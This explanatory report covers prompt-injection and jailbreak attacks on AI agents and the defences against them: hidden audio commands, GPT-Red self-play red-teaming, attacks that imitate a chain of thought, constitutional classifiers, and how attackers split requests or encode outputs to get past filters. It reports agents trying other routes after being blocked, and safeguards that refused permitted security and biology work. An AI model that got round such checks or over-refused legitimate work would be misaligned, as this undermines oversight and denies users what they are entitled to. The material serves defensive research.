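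The attack generally weakens as the loudspeaker moves farther from the device or turns away from it. In a separate experiment at half a metre, the average success rate fell from 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device to 28% when it was turned 90 degrees. The inaudible attacks on the phone also needed a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker, though foreign speech needs only an ordinary loudspeaker.

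A hidden voice gets around the instruction hierarchy more easily than a web page does, because it arrives through the microphone together with the user's voice, while a page arrives as a tool result, which has no authority. The system therefore has to work out who is speaking. The researchers built a defence that splits the recording into separate voices, compares the speakers, and blocks the input if a second speaker says something meaningful. It cut the success rate of foreign-language commands from 72% to 29%, and that of the best inaudible method from 82% to 34%.

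This defence also blocks some harmless instructions from users. Its false alarm rate was at most 1.5% in traffic, at a station, on a bus or in a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room. The defence is less reliable against a recording or a good imitation of the user's voice.

### How well current models resist

OpenAI's internal test measures defender success, the share of attack attempts that a model withstands. OpenAI reports that defender success on indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra reached 99.99% on direct injections.

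At a failure rate of 0.21%, a persistent attacker still has a good chance of succeeding. By the formula for repeated attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 19% after 100 attempts (1 − 0.9979^100) and about 88% after 1,000. At the old rate of 3.77%, it would have been about 98% after 100.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful when an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 inboxes. If the email is as effective as the average attack in the test, the expected number of agents that obey it is about two, whether or not the attempts are independent. But copies of the same model tend to react alike. In the extreme case, where they all react identically, there is a 99.79% chance that none obeys and a 0.21% chance that all 1,000 do. The formula would then greatly overstate the chance that at least one agent obeys and understate the chance that all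 of them do. Anthropic's browser test shows a milder form of this effect. Since 2.64% of attempts succeeded, ten independent attempts would have produced at least one success in 23% of the environments, but the actual share was 9%.

Astra's improvement was smaller on attacks from outside OpenAI. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI security, holds public contests in which people try to hijack agents, and builds a benchmark from attacks that worked on many models. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and control of a computer screen. After 15 attempts per scenario, the attack success rate was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, a threefold reduction. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and also uses GPT-Red in the internal test, which may partly explain the much larger gain there.

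| Model | Developer | Gray Swan success rate after 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |

The Claude and Gemini figures come from Anthropic and the GPT figures from OpenAI. The two companies used nearly the same attacks, one using 1,804 and the other 1,810. Fable 5.1's lead is probably real, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special defences against injection, while OpenAI submitted a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor in November.

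Google has disclosed less. In a mid-2026 comparison of developers' safety documents, VentureBeat found no published injection results for the Gemini 3 models, so the Gemini figure in the table comes from a competitor.

Scores from different editions of the benchmark are not comparable. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 at its release, less than half the figure in the table. Anthropic had meanwhile added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports.

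Only part of the benchmark tests vision. Fable 5.1's average of 1.0% combines 4.1% for screen control, where the agent works from what the screen shows, with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. OpenAI describes the attacks in its internal test as malicious instructions in third-party content, without mentioning images. Neither company reports a test with hidden speech, so the 99.79% is weak evidence about agents that take audio input.

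OpenAI also tested agents that came across a message board during a browsing task, where posts urged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had revised the scenario repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so Sol's rate does not show how often it would follow such instructions in ordinary use.

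An attacker who can adapt does much better than these scores suggest. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 57% of the attempts succeeded, and 38 of the scenarios had at least one success. With classifiers checking for injections, the rate fell to 13%, but 36 scenarios still had at least one success.

Most of this weakness came from another safeguard, a classifier meant to stop malicious users from hacking. When it blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, which made honest users easier to attack. Every successful attack was against Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

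Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard, because real attackers don't know the exact setting in which an agent will work, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Repeated attempts on the victim do carry that risk, but an attacker can open an account, practice on their own copy of the agent, and send the victim only an attack that worked.

### Limiting the damage when an attack works

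In December 2025, according to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Careful developers therefore assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and they restrict what it can do when that happens.

The oldest method is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. An agent that summarises email does not need permission to send it, and without that permission it cannot forward messages even if an injection fools it. TechRepublic also recommends that ordinary software check every tool call against what the user is authorised to do. Persuasive text has no effect on such software. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red got an agent running an office vending machine to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents. A fixed minimum price in the sales software would have prevented this.

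The restrictions have to be complete, because agents look for ways around them. In tests without any injection, OpenAI found that Sol tried another route in 64% of runs after being blocked, for example by a denied login, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of these cases were minor, but a hijacked agent could be just as persistent. Even an agent that cannot send email may leak data by putting it into a web address it opens or displays. Google therefore removes suspicious links from Gemini's output, among other defences.

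Users lose the most from least privilege where agents are most useful. An assistant that answers routine mail has to read private messages and send new ones, and that combination exposes it to attack. The user can either give up the feature or accept the risk.

Requiring confirmation is a compromise, since the agent keeps the permission but has to ask before using it. OpenAI measured the effect in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. A policy stating when to ask cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% and its overall rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's overall rate was already lower and fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of data leaks did not improve.

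Those were the agents' own mistakes. Injection adds another problem because the confirmation policy is itself an instruction to the model, so an attack that takes control of the model may also stop it from requesting confirmation. Confirmation is more reliable when the payment or mail software prompts the user directly. Either way, an agent is of little use if the user has to approve every step, and people who approve dozens of requests a day will probably stop reading them.

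A third approach keeps untrusted data away from the model that makes decisions. In CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind and academic researchers published in 2025, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the emails or web pages but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software then executes the plan, tracks the source of each piece of data, and checks the data against security rules before every tool call. An instruction in an email can still distort what the second model extracts, but it cannot add a step to the plan.

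On a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. The loss is greater for tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads, such as following a manual, because the first model has to plan the steps before the agent reads the manual. CaMeL also requires a request that certainly comes from the user, which a voice agent in a crowded room can't guarantee.

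## Training a model to resist attacks

Limits on an agent's permissions reduce the damage from a successful attack. Developers also try to make attacks fail, mainly through adversarial training, in which they attack a model during its training and correct it whenever an attack works. Goodfellow and colleagues did this for digit recognition in 2014. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) expressed the idea in a formula that later work builds on.

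### The inner search and the outer update

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to make its loss on the correct answers small. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has altered every example in the most damaging way allowed:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training picture, y is its correct label, and δ is a change to its pixels. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those that shift each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255. L is the loss, θ is the network's weights, and E is the average over the training examples. The attacker searches for the change that raises the loss most (the inner max), and the developer searches for the weights that keep this worst-case loss lowest on average (the outer min).

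Training alternates between the two:

1. For each picture in a small batch, search for the change in S that raises the loss most.
2. Adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss on the altered pictures.
3. Take a new batch and search again, because the new weights may have different weak spots.

The search uses projected gradient descent, as the attacks on multimodal models did, but it raises the loss on the right answer instead of lowering the loss on a harmful one. Each search step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues used 40 search steps for handwritten digits and seven for small colour photographs, so training on the photographs took about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

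If the search always found the worst change, a low loss would guarantee that no change in S could fool the network on those examples. Gradient search isn't guaranteed to find the worst change, but when the researchers started it from 100,000 random points around the same picture, it reached very similar losses every time. This suggests that other attackers who use gradients probably can't do much better.

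On digits, the resulting network classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. An ordinary network fell to 6.4% under a much weaker attack. The defence worked less well on photographs, where it got 87.3% of unaltered images right and 45.8% of attacked ones. The same network with ordinary training got 95.2% of unaltered photographs right, so the defence lowered accuracy on them by about eight percentage points. Robustness also required larger networks. Small ones trained against the strong attack gave every picture the same label.

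The training protects a model only against the kinds of attack that the inner search explores. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against large changes computed in a single step, the networks had no resistance to the multi-step search. Their digit-recognition network withstood changes up to the size used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the changes were slightly larger.

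This limitation is worse for language models because nobody can write down S. A developer can limit how much each pixel in an image changes, but can't list every way to reword a request or plant an instruction in a web page. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) compares the result to whack-a-mole, in which developers train against known attacks and attackers find new ones.

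### GPT-Red

OpenAI's response was to train a language model to do the inner search. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) already described an automated attacker for the company's browser agent. Its successor, GPT-Red, attacks many kinds of agent, and OpenAI keeps it for internal use. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain how they trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. GPT-Red and a group of defender models learn at the same time, a method called self-play. One round works as follows:

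1. The training software picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attack, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the attack. It can also write code to test many variants.
3. GPT-Red submits a final version. Automatic checks reject it, with zero reward, if it breaks the rules of the scenario.
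4. The software inserts a valid attack into the defender's task, and the defender continues from there.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes the user's task.
6. The software updates both models.

Without the requirement to complete the task, a defender could earn full marks by refusing to do anything.

Every scenario has a threat model that limits what GPT-Red can change and what it has access to. In an indirect injection, GPT-Red is allowed to change a single tool result, such as one search result or the body of one email, or a few unimportant files. It is not allowed to change files that contain the user's instructions. It usually has access to the user's latest message and the content it is about to alter. Sometimes it also has access to the defender's whole run and the token probabilities, which is more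 than most real attackers would have.

For jailbreaks, the score measures how close the defender's answer is to a maximally harmful one. GPT-Red tries to raise this score and the defender to lower it. The checks reject requests that already contain the harmful material and only ask for something like a translation, because the answer would give an attacker nothing new.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many different defenders, it had to probe each one for its particular weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues also compared self-play with training against attackers that did not learn, and self-play produced the most robust defenders.

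OpenAI trained GPT-Red starting from the weights of GPT-5.5, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of its recent production models. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, as it had done with weaker predecessors for earlier models.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, using scenarios from a 2025 public contest in indirect prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while the humans succeeded in 13%.

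Special training accounts for only part of this lead. According to Wallace and colleagues, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write one attack without testing it, and much better when it could test its attacks on the defender and revise them. They also warn that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. The contest couldn't test this because it fixed the scenarios and goals in advance.

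GPT-Red found at least one kind of attack that was new to OpenAI. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and GPT-Red learned to write attacks that imitate this text, so that the defender treats the attacker's instructions as its own earlier conclusions. OpenAI reports that such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the benchmark Wallace and colleagues describe, the rate fell from 94.8% to 4.1%.

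### What a score against one's own attacker shows

GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol only 0.05% of the time, partly because the model had trained on such attacks. The result is good evidence that the training worked, but weak evidence of how well the model would resist an attacker who works differently.

Wallace and colleagues therefore kept some material out of GPT-5.6's training:

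- GPT-Red attacked the new model afresh in the contest scenarios, which neither model had trained on. Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. This is an average over attempts, so it is not comparable with the 84% of scenarios above.
- They took a set of GPT-Red's attacks, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one set of tasks in each domain and the whole domain of coding agents. On these tests, GPT-5.6 withstood between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.
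- They replayed the attacks that people had written for the contest. None succeeded, apart from one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success.

The second result looks the worst, but half to nine-tenths is not an estimate of everyday resistance, because the attacks were unusually strong and grading errors can keep any model below 100%. It still shows that robustness carried over only partly to harder attacks and unfamiliar tasks. The third result looks perfect, but the human attackers had no chance to adapt to the new model.

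OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra came closer to measuring resistance to a new attacker. In its fixed jailbreak tests, half of the prompts came from an attacker that had produced no training data. OpenAI also used separate attackers that hold long conversations and adjust to Astra's answers, which it describes as quite different from those used in training. Astra resisted these adaptive attackers better than earlier models did. This is stronger evidence than any score against GPT-Red, because the attackers were unfamiliar and adaptive.

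The fixed tests are less useful for comparing models because OpenAI built them from prompts designed to jailbreak its past models, which makes those models look worse than Astra. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, but this comparison may have the same problem.

A held-out attacker from the same company may also miss the same kinds of attack as the one used in training. Astra, for example, improved much less against Gray Swan's indirect injections than against OpenAI's own. Developers therefore need outside attackers as well as held-out ones.

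A model can also become more robust simply by doing less. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities did not suffer, but its announcement gives no figures. It reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely and also refused fewer harmless ones. If these claims are right, adversarial training of language models need not cause the loss of ordinary performance that Mądry and colleagues found with photographs, perhaps because the defenders are rewarded for finishing their tasks.

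### Training with pictures and sound

OpenAI's published account of GPT-Red describes training with images but not with sound. In the image scenarios, GPT-Red has to deliver its attack as a picture, which it makes with an image generator. It may alter a limited part of a web page screenshot, such as a banner advertisement, or replace a scanned document if the new version keeps the facts the user needs. In one example, it produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt that included an address for sending out stolen data.

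These attacks consist of text and objects that the defender can read. GPT-Red does not compute tiny pixel changes from the defender's gradients, so training on its pictures may do little against such changes. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks than on other attacks, and discuss no separate results for images. Astra generally scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on disallowed requests that combine text and pictures, but those tests don't involve an adaptive attacker.

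If safety training on text does not carry over to a new channel, the obvious remedy is to add training examples from that channel, such as harmful requests spoken aloud or split between a picture and a text prompt. A similar self-play loop could work for sound if the attacker had a speech generator. The loop would also need scenarios with commands hidden in background audio.

Computed pixel changes require a different defence, which starts with the vision encoder. Adversarial training of image networks has improved since 2017, but the improvement has taken a lot of resources. Zaremba and colleagues cite a network with about a billion weights, trained on about five billion examples. It classified 83.9% of ordinary photographs correctly but only 71% of attacked ones, even though the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 4 steps.

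Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, put encoders from this line of research into LLaVA. They then attacked the model with full knowledge of its weights, using changes of up to 8 steps. The caption scores below measure agreement with human-written captions, and the other scores are the share of questions about pictures that the model answered correctly.

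| Encoder and training | Captions, ordinary pictures | Captions, attacked | Questions, ordinary pictures | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary encoder, adversarial training of the rest of the model | 54.8 | 0.8 | 36.5% | about 0% |
| Ordinary encoder made more robust afterwards (FARE) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Encoder with adversarial training on pictures and text from the web | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
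| The same encoder, adversarial training of the rest of the model | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The second row shows the risk of adding robustness late. When the encoder was fragile, adversarial training of the language model and the projection layer almost halved the caption score on ordinary pictures and gave no protection. With a robust encoder, the same training helped a little. Malik and colleagues say FARE did less well than the web-trained encoder because its developers kept its output close to the original encoder's so that it would fit existing models.

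Even the best version lost more than half of its caption score under attack. The loss on ordinary pictures may also be larger than the table shows. The 92.1 comes from the paper's text, but the paper's results for the two sets of pictures average 88.8. If that average is right, the loss from the extra training is nearly twice as large. Accuracy fell more on questions that require reading text in pictures than on most tasks, from 42.9% with the ordinary encoder to 36.3% with the most robust version, which is a serious loss for an agent that works from screenshots.

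The robust web-trained encoder has another drawback that doesn't show up on clear pictures. As simulated fog went from its mildest to its strongest level, the caption score fell by 14% with the ordinary encoder and by 61% with the robust one. For reduced contrast, the falls were 31% and 95%. However, the robust encoder did better than the ordinary one under heavy image compression.

The training also helped against jailbreaks, although it included none. Malik and colleagues paired computed pictures with about 1,200 provocative prompts. With changes of up to 16 steps, the model gave 573 toxic answers with the ordinary encoder and 196 with the most robust version. With changes of up to 128 steps, it gave 541 and 261, but 626 with FARE, more than with the ordinary encoder. FARE's training covered changes of only up to 4 steps, so its robustness, too, did not extend beyond the attacks used in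 training.

### Reasoning as a defence

Adversarial training requires developers to have some idea of what attacks to expect. Reasoning might help against unforeseen attacks, because a model that has learned its developer's rules can work out how they apply to an unusual request before it answers. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to use their chain of thought this way. For Astra, the training included a large set of examples of how the Model Spec applies to real situations.

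Zaremba and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack. They varied the reasoning time of two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. Many of the tests were simple arithmetic problems. The attacker controlled a marked part of the message, which the model had instructions to ignore, and tried to make the model give a wrong answer, such as 42. In one run, the attacker filled this part with problems that all had the answer 42. The model identified the pattern in its chain of thought, restated the instruction to ignore that part, and multiplied 66 by 53 correctly.

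In these tests, stronger attacks succeeded more often, but at any given strength the success rate tended towards zero as the model thought longer. Instructions planted in a web page also stopped working in most settings. Forty human red-teamers, who did not know how long the model was thinking, needed an average of 11 attempts to succeed at the lowest thinking-time setting, about 16 at each of the three middle settings, and 22.6 at the highest.

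Zaremba and colleagues also tested a version of o1 on photographs with pixel changes computed to fool Google's Bard, and it labelled more of them correctly when it reasoned for longer. Because the changes weren't computed to fool o1, this result shows resistance only to attacks transferred from other models.

Longer thinking helped little when the rules were unclear. An AI attacker that could word its questions freely consistently obtained information relevant to harmful requests within a few attempts, however long the model thought. It often did so by removing any sign of bad intent. Requests in the past tense, such as how people used to plagiarise without being caught, also kept working. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but cannot repair a vague one. They argue that in many cases the model had not failed, because its answers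 did not break OpenAI's policies. This is a fair defence of the model, but the attacker still gets the information.

An attacker can also interfere with a model's thinking. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini think less, which made it easier to fool, although a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning. At all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of runs with the most thinking than in typical runs, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops.

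In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) later found the same benefit in smaller open models. But they also report that more thinking consistently makes a model less robust if the attacker has access to its intermediate reasoning. This is presumably because a longer chain of thought has more places where something harmful can appear. The benefit therefore depends partly on whether a product keeps its reasoning hidden.

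*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra thinking helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and suggests that even light training on attacked data would make that thinking more effective. The 2026 results fit this. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 against direct injections, both at high reasoning levels. Long reasoning did not protect the older GPT-5.1 from attacks that imitate a chain of thought. These attacks exploited that reasoning and nearly always worked.

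One of their examples, an indirect injection, shows the difference. A user asked for the programme of a youth football camp, and a search result contained a planted instruction to tell parents to pay their fees into a particular bank account. GPT-5.1 judged the instruction appropriate in its chain of thought and put the account into the document. GPT-5.6 identified the text as a malicious injection and ignored it.

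## Filters and monitoring around the model

Besides adversarial training, developers put classifiers around the model, which they can retrain without changing the model. Anthropic turned to classifiers partly because models it had trained to refuse successful attacks did not reliably refuse when the setting changed, for example from ordinary text to code. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting system, which blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

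### From written rules to a classifier

The system starts from a "constitution", a list in plain language of the kinds of content to permit and to block. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes obtaining restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The permitted list includes explaining school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The researchers turn these rules into classifiers in four steps:

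1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
3. The researchers add harmless conversations collected from contractors, so that the classifiers learn what ordinary use looks like.
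4. They train one language model on the labelled requests and another on the labelled answers.

If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples, without having to collect real ones.

Users expect to read an answer while the model is still writing it, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as this estimate passes a threshold. To teach the classifier to do this, the researchers penalise its errors at every point in an example:

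loss = Σₖ error(y, p(harmful | t₁, …, tₖ))

Here t₁ to tₖ are the first k tokens of the answer, p is the classifier's estimate, and y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. During training, the researchers gradually replace each estimate with the highest one so far in the answer, because in use a single estimate above the threshold ends the answer.

Some harmful text can still reach the user before the system blocks an answer. Sharma and colleagues cut off 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts at the point where they were blocked, and 1.17% of the answers already contained something harmful.

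### Paid attackers against the first version

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours, a figure based partly on their own reports. They had to get answers to ten questions about weapons. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One seemed to at first, but this was because a flaw in the surrounding software released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

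The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have released it. The researchers then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations) in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The prototype had withstood paid attackers, but they had not tried to break this version, so Sharma and colleagues did not show that a single system could both withstand people and be practical.

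They concentrate on universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training needs reliable help with nearly all of them. In a simple model of a 50-step process, they assume an attacker gets a full answer at 60% of the steps and a half-detailed one at the rest. The chance of completing the process then falls by a factor of about 100,000. The real reduction could be far smaller, because the model treats the steps as independent and leaves out the chance to recover from a mistake by asking again.

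### The 2026 successor

People later found universal jailbreaks for this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces them to two weaknesses. Attackers split a request up and scattered the pieces through harmless material, such as computer code, so that the input classifier did not detect it. They also had the model answer in substitute words, which the output classifier passed as harmless because it checked the answer without the request.

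Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one disguise and 32% under another. The gap between the two disguises suggests that attackers can find ones that reduce the model's performance less.

The new system uses an "exchange classifier", which judges each answer together with the request that led to it. This made it harder for attackers to find disguises that worked, but it took 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce computation, the researchers then split the work into two stages. A lightweight first stage checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The first stage can be oversensitive because a false alarm there leads only to a second check. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, in which a fast classifier first decides whether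 a conversation concerns biology.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the main model computes anyway. While writing each token, the model produces a long list of internal activations, a. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a medium-sized open model, this calculation takes about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. In training, the researchers average the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not trigger a block. In use, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system combines the two stages' scores with nearly equal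 weight.

Anthropic again paid people to attack each version, this time by trying to get answers to eight questions. The table counts the techniques that got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attackers' queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
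| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the 2025 design got the model to answer all eight questions, as did one against the exchange classifier. In about 1,700 hours, nobody in the programme found a jailbreak that did this against the final version.

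The reduction in compute is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. If the final version were exactly as weak as the 2025 design, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the rewards and the questions between rounds. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

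Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 study, but their own version of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073%. So most of the improvement came before the new architecture.

### Where to set the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and the developer decides how high it must be before the system blocks a request. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests it knows are probably harmless, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin also limits the damage from weak jailbreaks, since one that gets slightly past the threshold may unlock only requests from the margin, which were unlikely to do harm.

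Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers should block everything in the first two: prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as developing exploits. They also block a large fraction of the third category, lower-risk work such as scanning public systems. Requests in the fourth category, which includes debugging and analysing logs, should pass, but the classifiers block some of them as a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

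Even a small error rate affects many people. If a service receives 10 million harmless requests a day and its false-positive rate is 0.5%, it blocks 50,000 of them. If it also receives 1,000 harmful requests and catches 95% of those, it blocks 50,950 requests in total, of which only 950, or about one in 54, are harmful. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would reduce the wrongly blocked requests to 5,000, still about five times the number of harmful requests caught.

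The rate per request also understates how often a user runs into a block. Over a session of 20 harmless requests, a 0.5% rate gives a 9.5% chance of at least one block, if the errors are independent. But errors cluster by subject, so a virologist may see blocks far more often than a novelist. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but this average is a poor measure of how often they interrupted people in the affected professions.

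### What users and security defenders lost

Anthropic admitted at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". They restricted biology most. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company released the model with almost all biology questions blocked because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. This cut biology interventions by about 85%, and people could again ask about symptoms or laboratory results. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so biologists still could not use Fable 5 for professional research or drug development.

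Security workers could no longer use the model for much of their daily work, including authorised penetration tests and bug bounty hunting. The problem initially got worse after a reported jailbreak in June, when Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

With the next model, in September, users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, according to *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of this drop comes from a policy change, because Anthropic now allows the model to search for vulnerabilities, though it still blocks penetration testing and exploit development. The figure therefore does not measure how much better the classifiers distinguish harmless from harmful requests.

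A benchmark gives a rough idea of how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%.

That gap would probably be wider if blocked users got no answer. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that blocked requests to Fable 5 go to the less capable Opus 4.8, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Since August, those about biology have gone to Opus 5. The fallback still gives honest users an answer while limiting attackers to what the weaker model can do. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 with its safeguards therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8.

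The fallback can expose an agent's user to prompt injections that the stronger model would have resisted, as Gray Swan's coding test showed. It also reveals to attackers that a classifier has caught them, so they know to try something else.

Anthropic at first hid the intervention only for requests about developing frontier AI, as the software developer Willison (2026) pointed out the day after launch. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would covertly make the answers less effective, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A hidden measure gives attackers less to learn from, but an honest user who triggers it by mistake gets a poor answer without knowing why. Two days after launch, Anthropic switched these requests to the ordinary fallback.

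### When layers fail together

Developers combine refusal training with classifiers so that one can stop what the other misses. Suppose that training stops 90% of attacks and that a classifier, tested separately, stops 95%. If the two fail independently, the classifier also stops 95% of the attacks that get past training, and 10% × 5% = 0.5% succeed. The general formula is

share that succeeds = P(training fails) × P(classifier fails, given that training failed)

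The second factor may be much higher than 5%, because attacks that get past the model's training may also be more likely to get past the classifier. If it is 30%, then 3% of attacks succeed. In the worst case, every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the training, and 5% succeed, ten times the result of the simple calculation.

Sharma and colleagues measured the layers in sequence on a sample of prompts from their paid attackers, so their figures include any overlap between the layers.

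| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Training stopped only an eighth of the attacks that worked on the unprotected model. The input classifier stopped six-sevenths of the remainder, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of the rest. The final success rate of 0.5% matches the invented example, but here the classifiers accounted for most of the reduction. Even the unprotected model gave few harmful answers, probably because many attackers had changed their questions so much that the answers no longer helped with a weapon.

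Encoded messages can defeat several layers because the code may be unlike anything in either the model's refusal training or the input classifier's examples. If the attacker has the model reply in code, the output classifier may miss the answer too. A picture can get past an input filter more simply if the filter receives only text.

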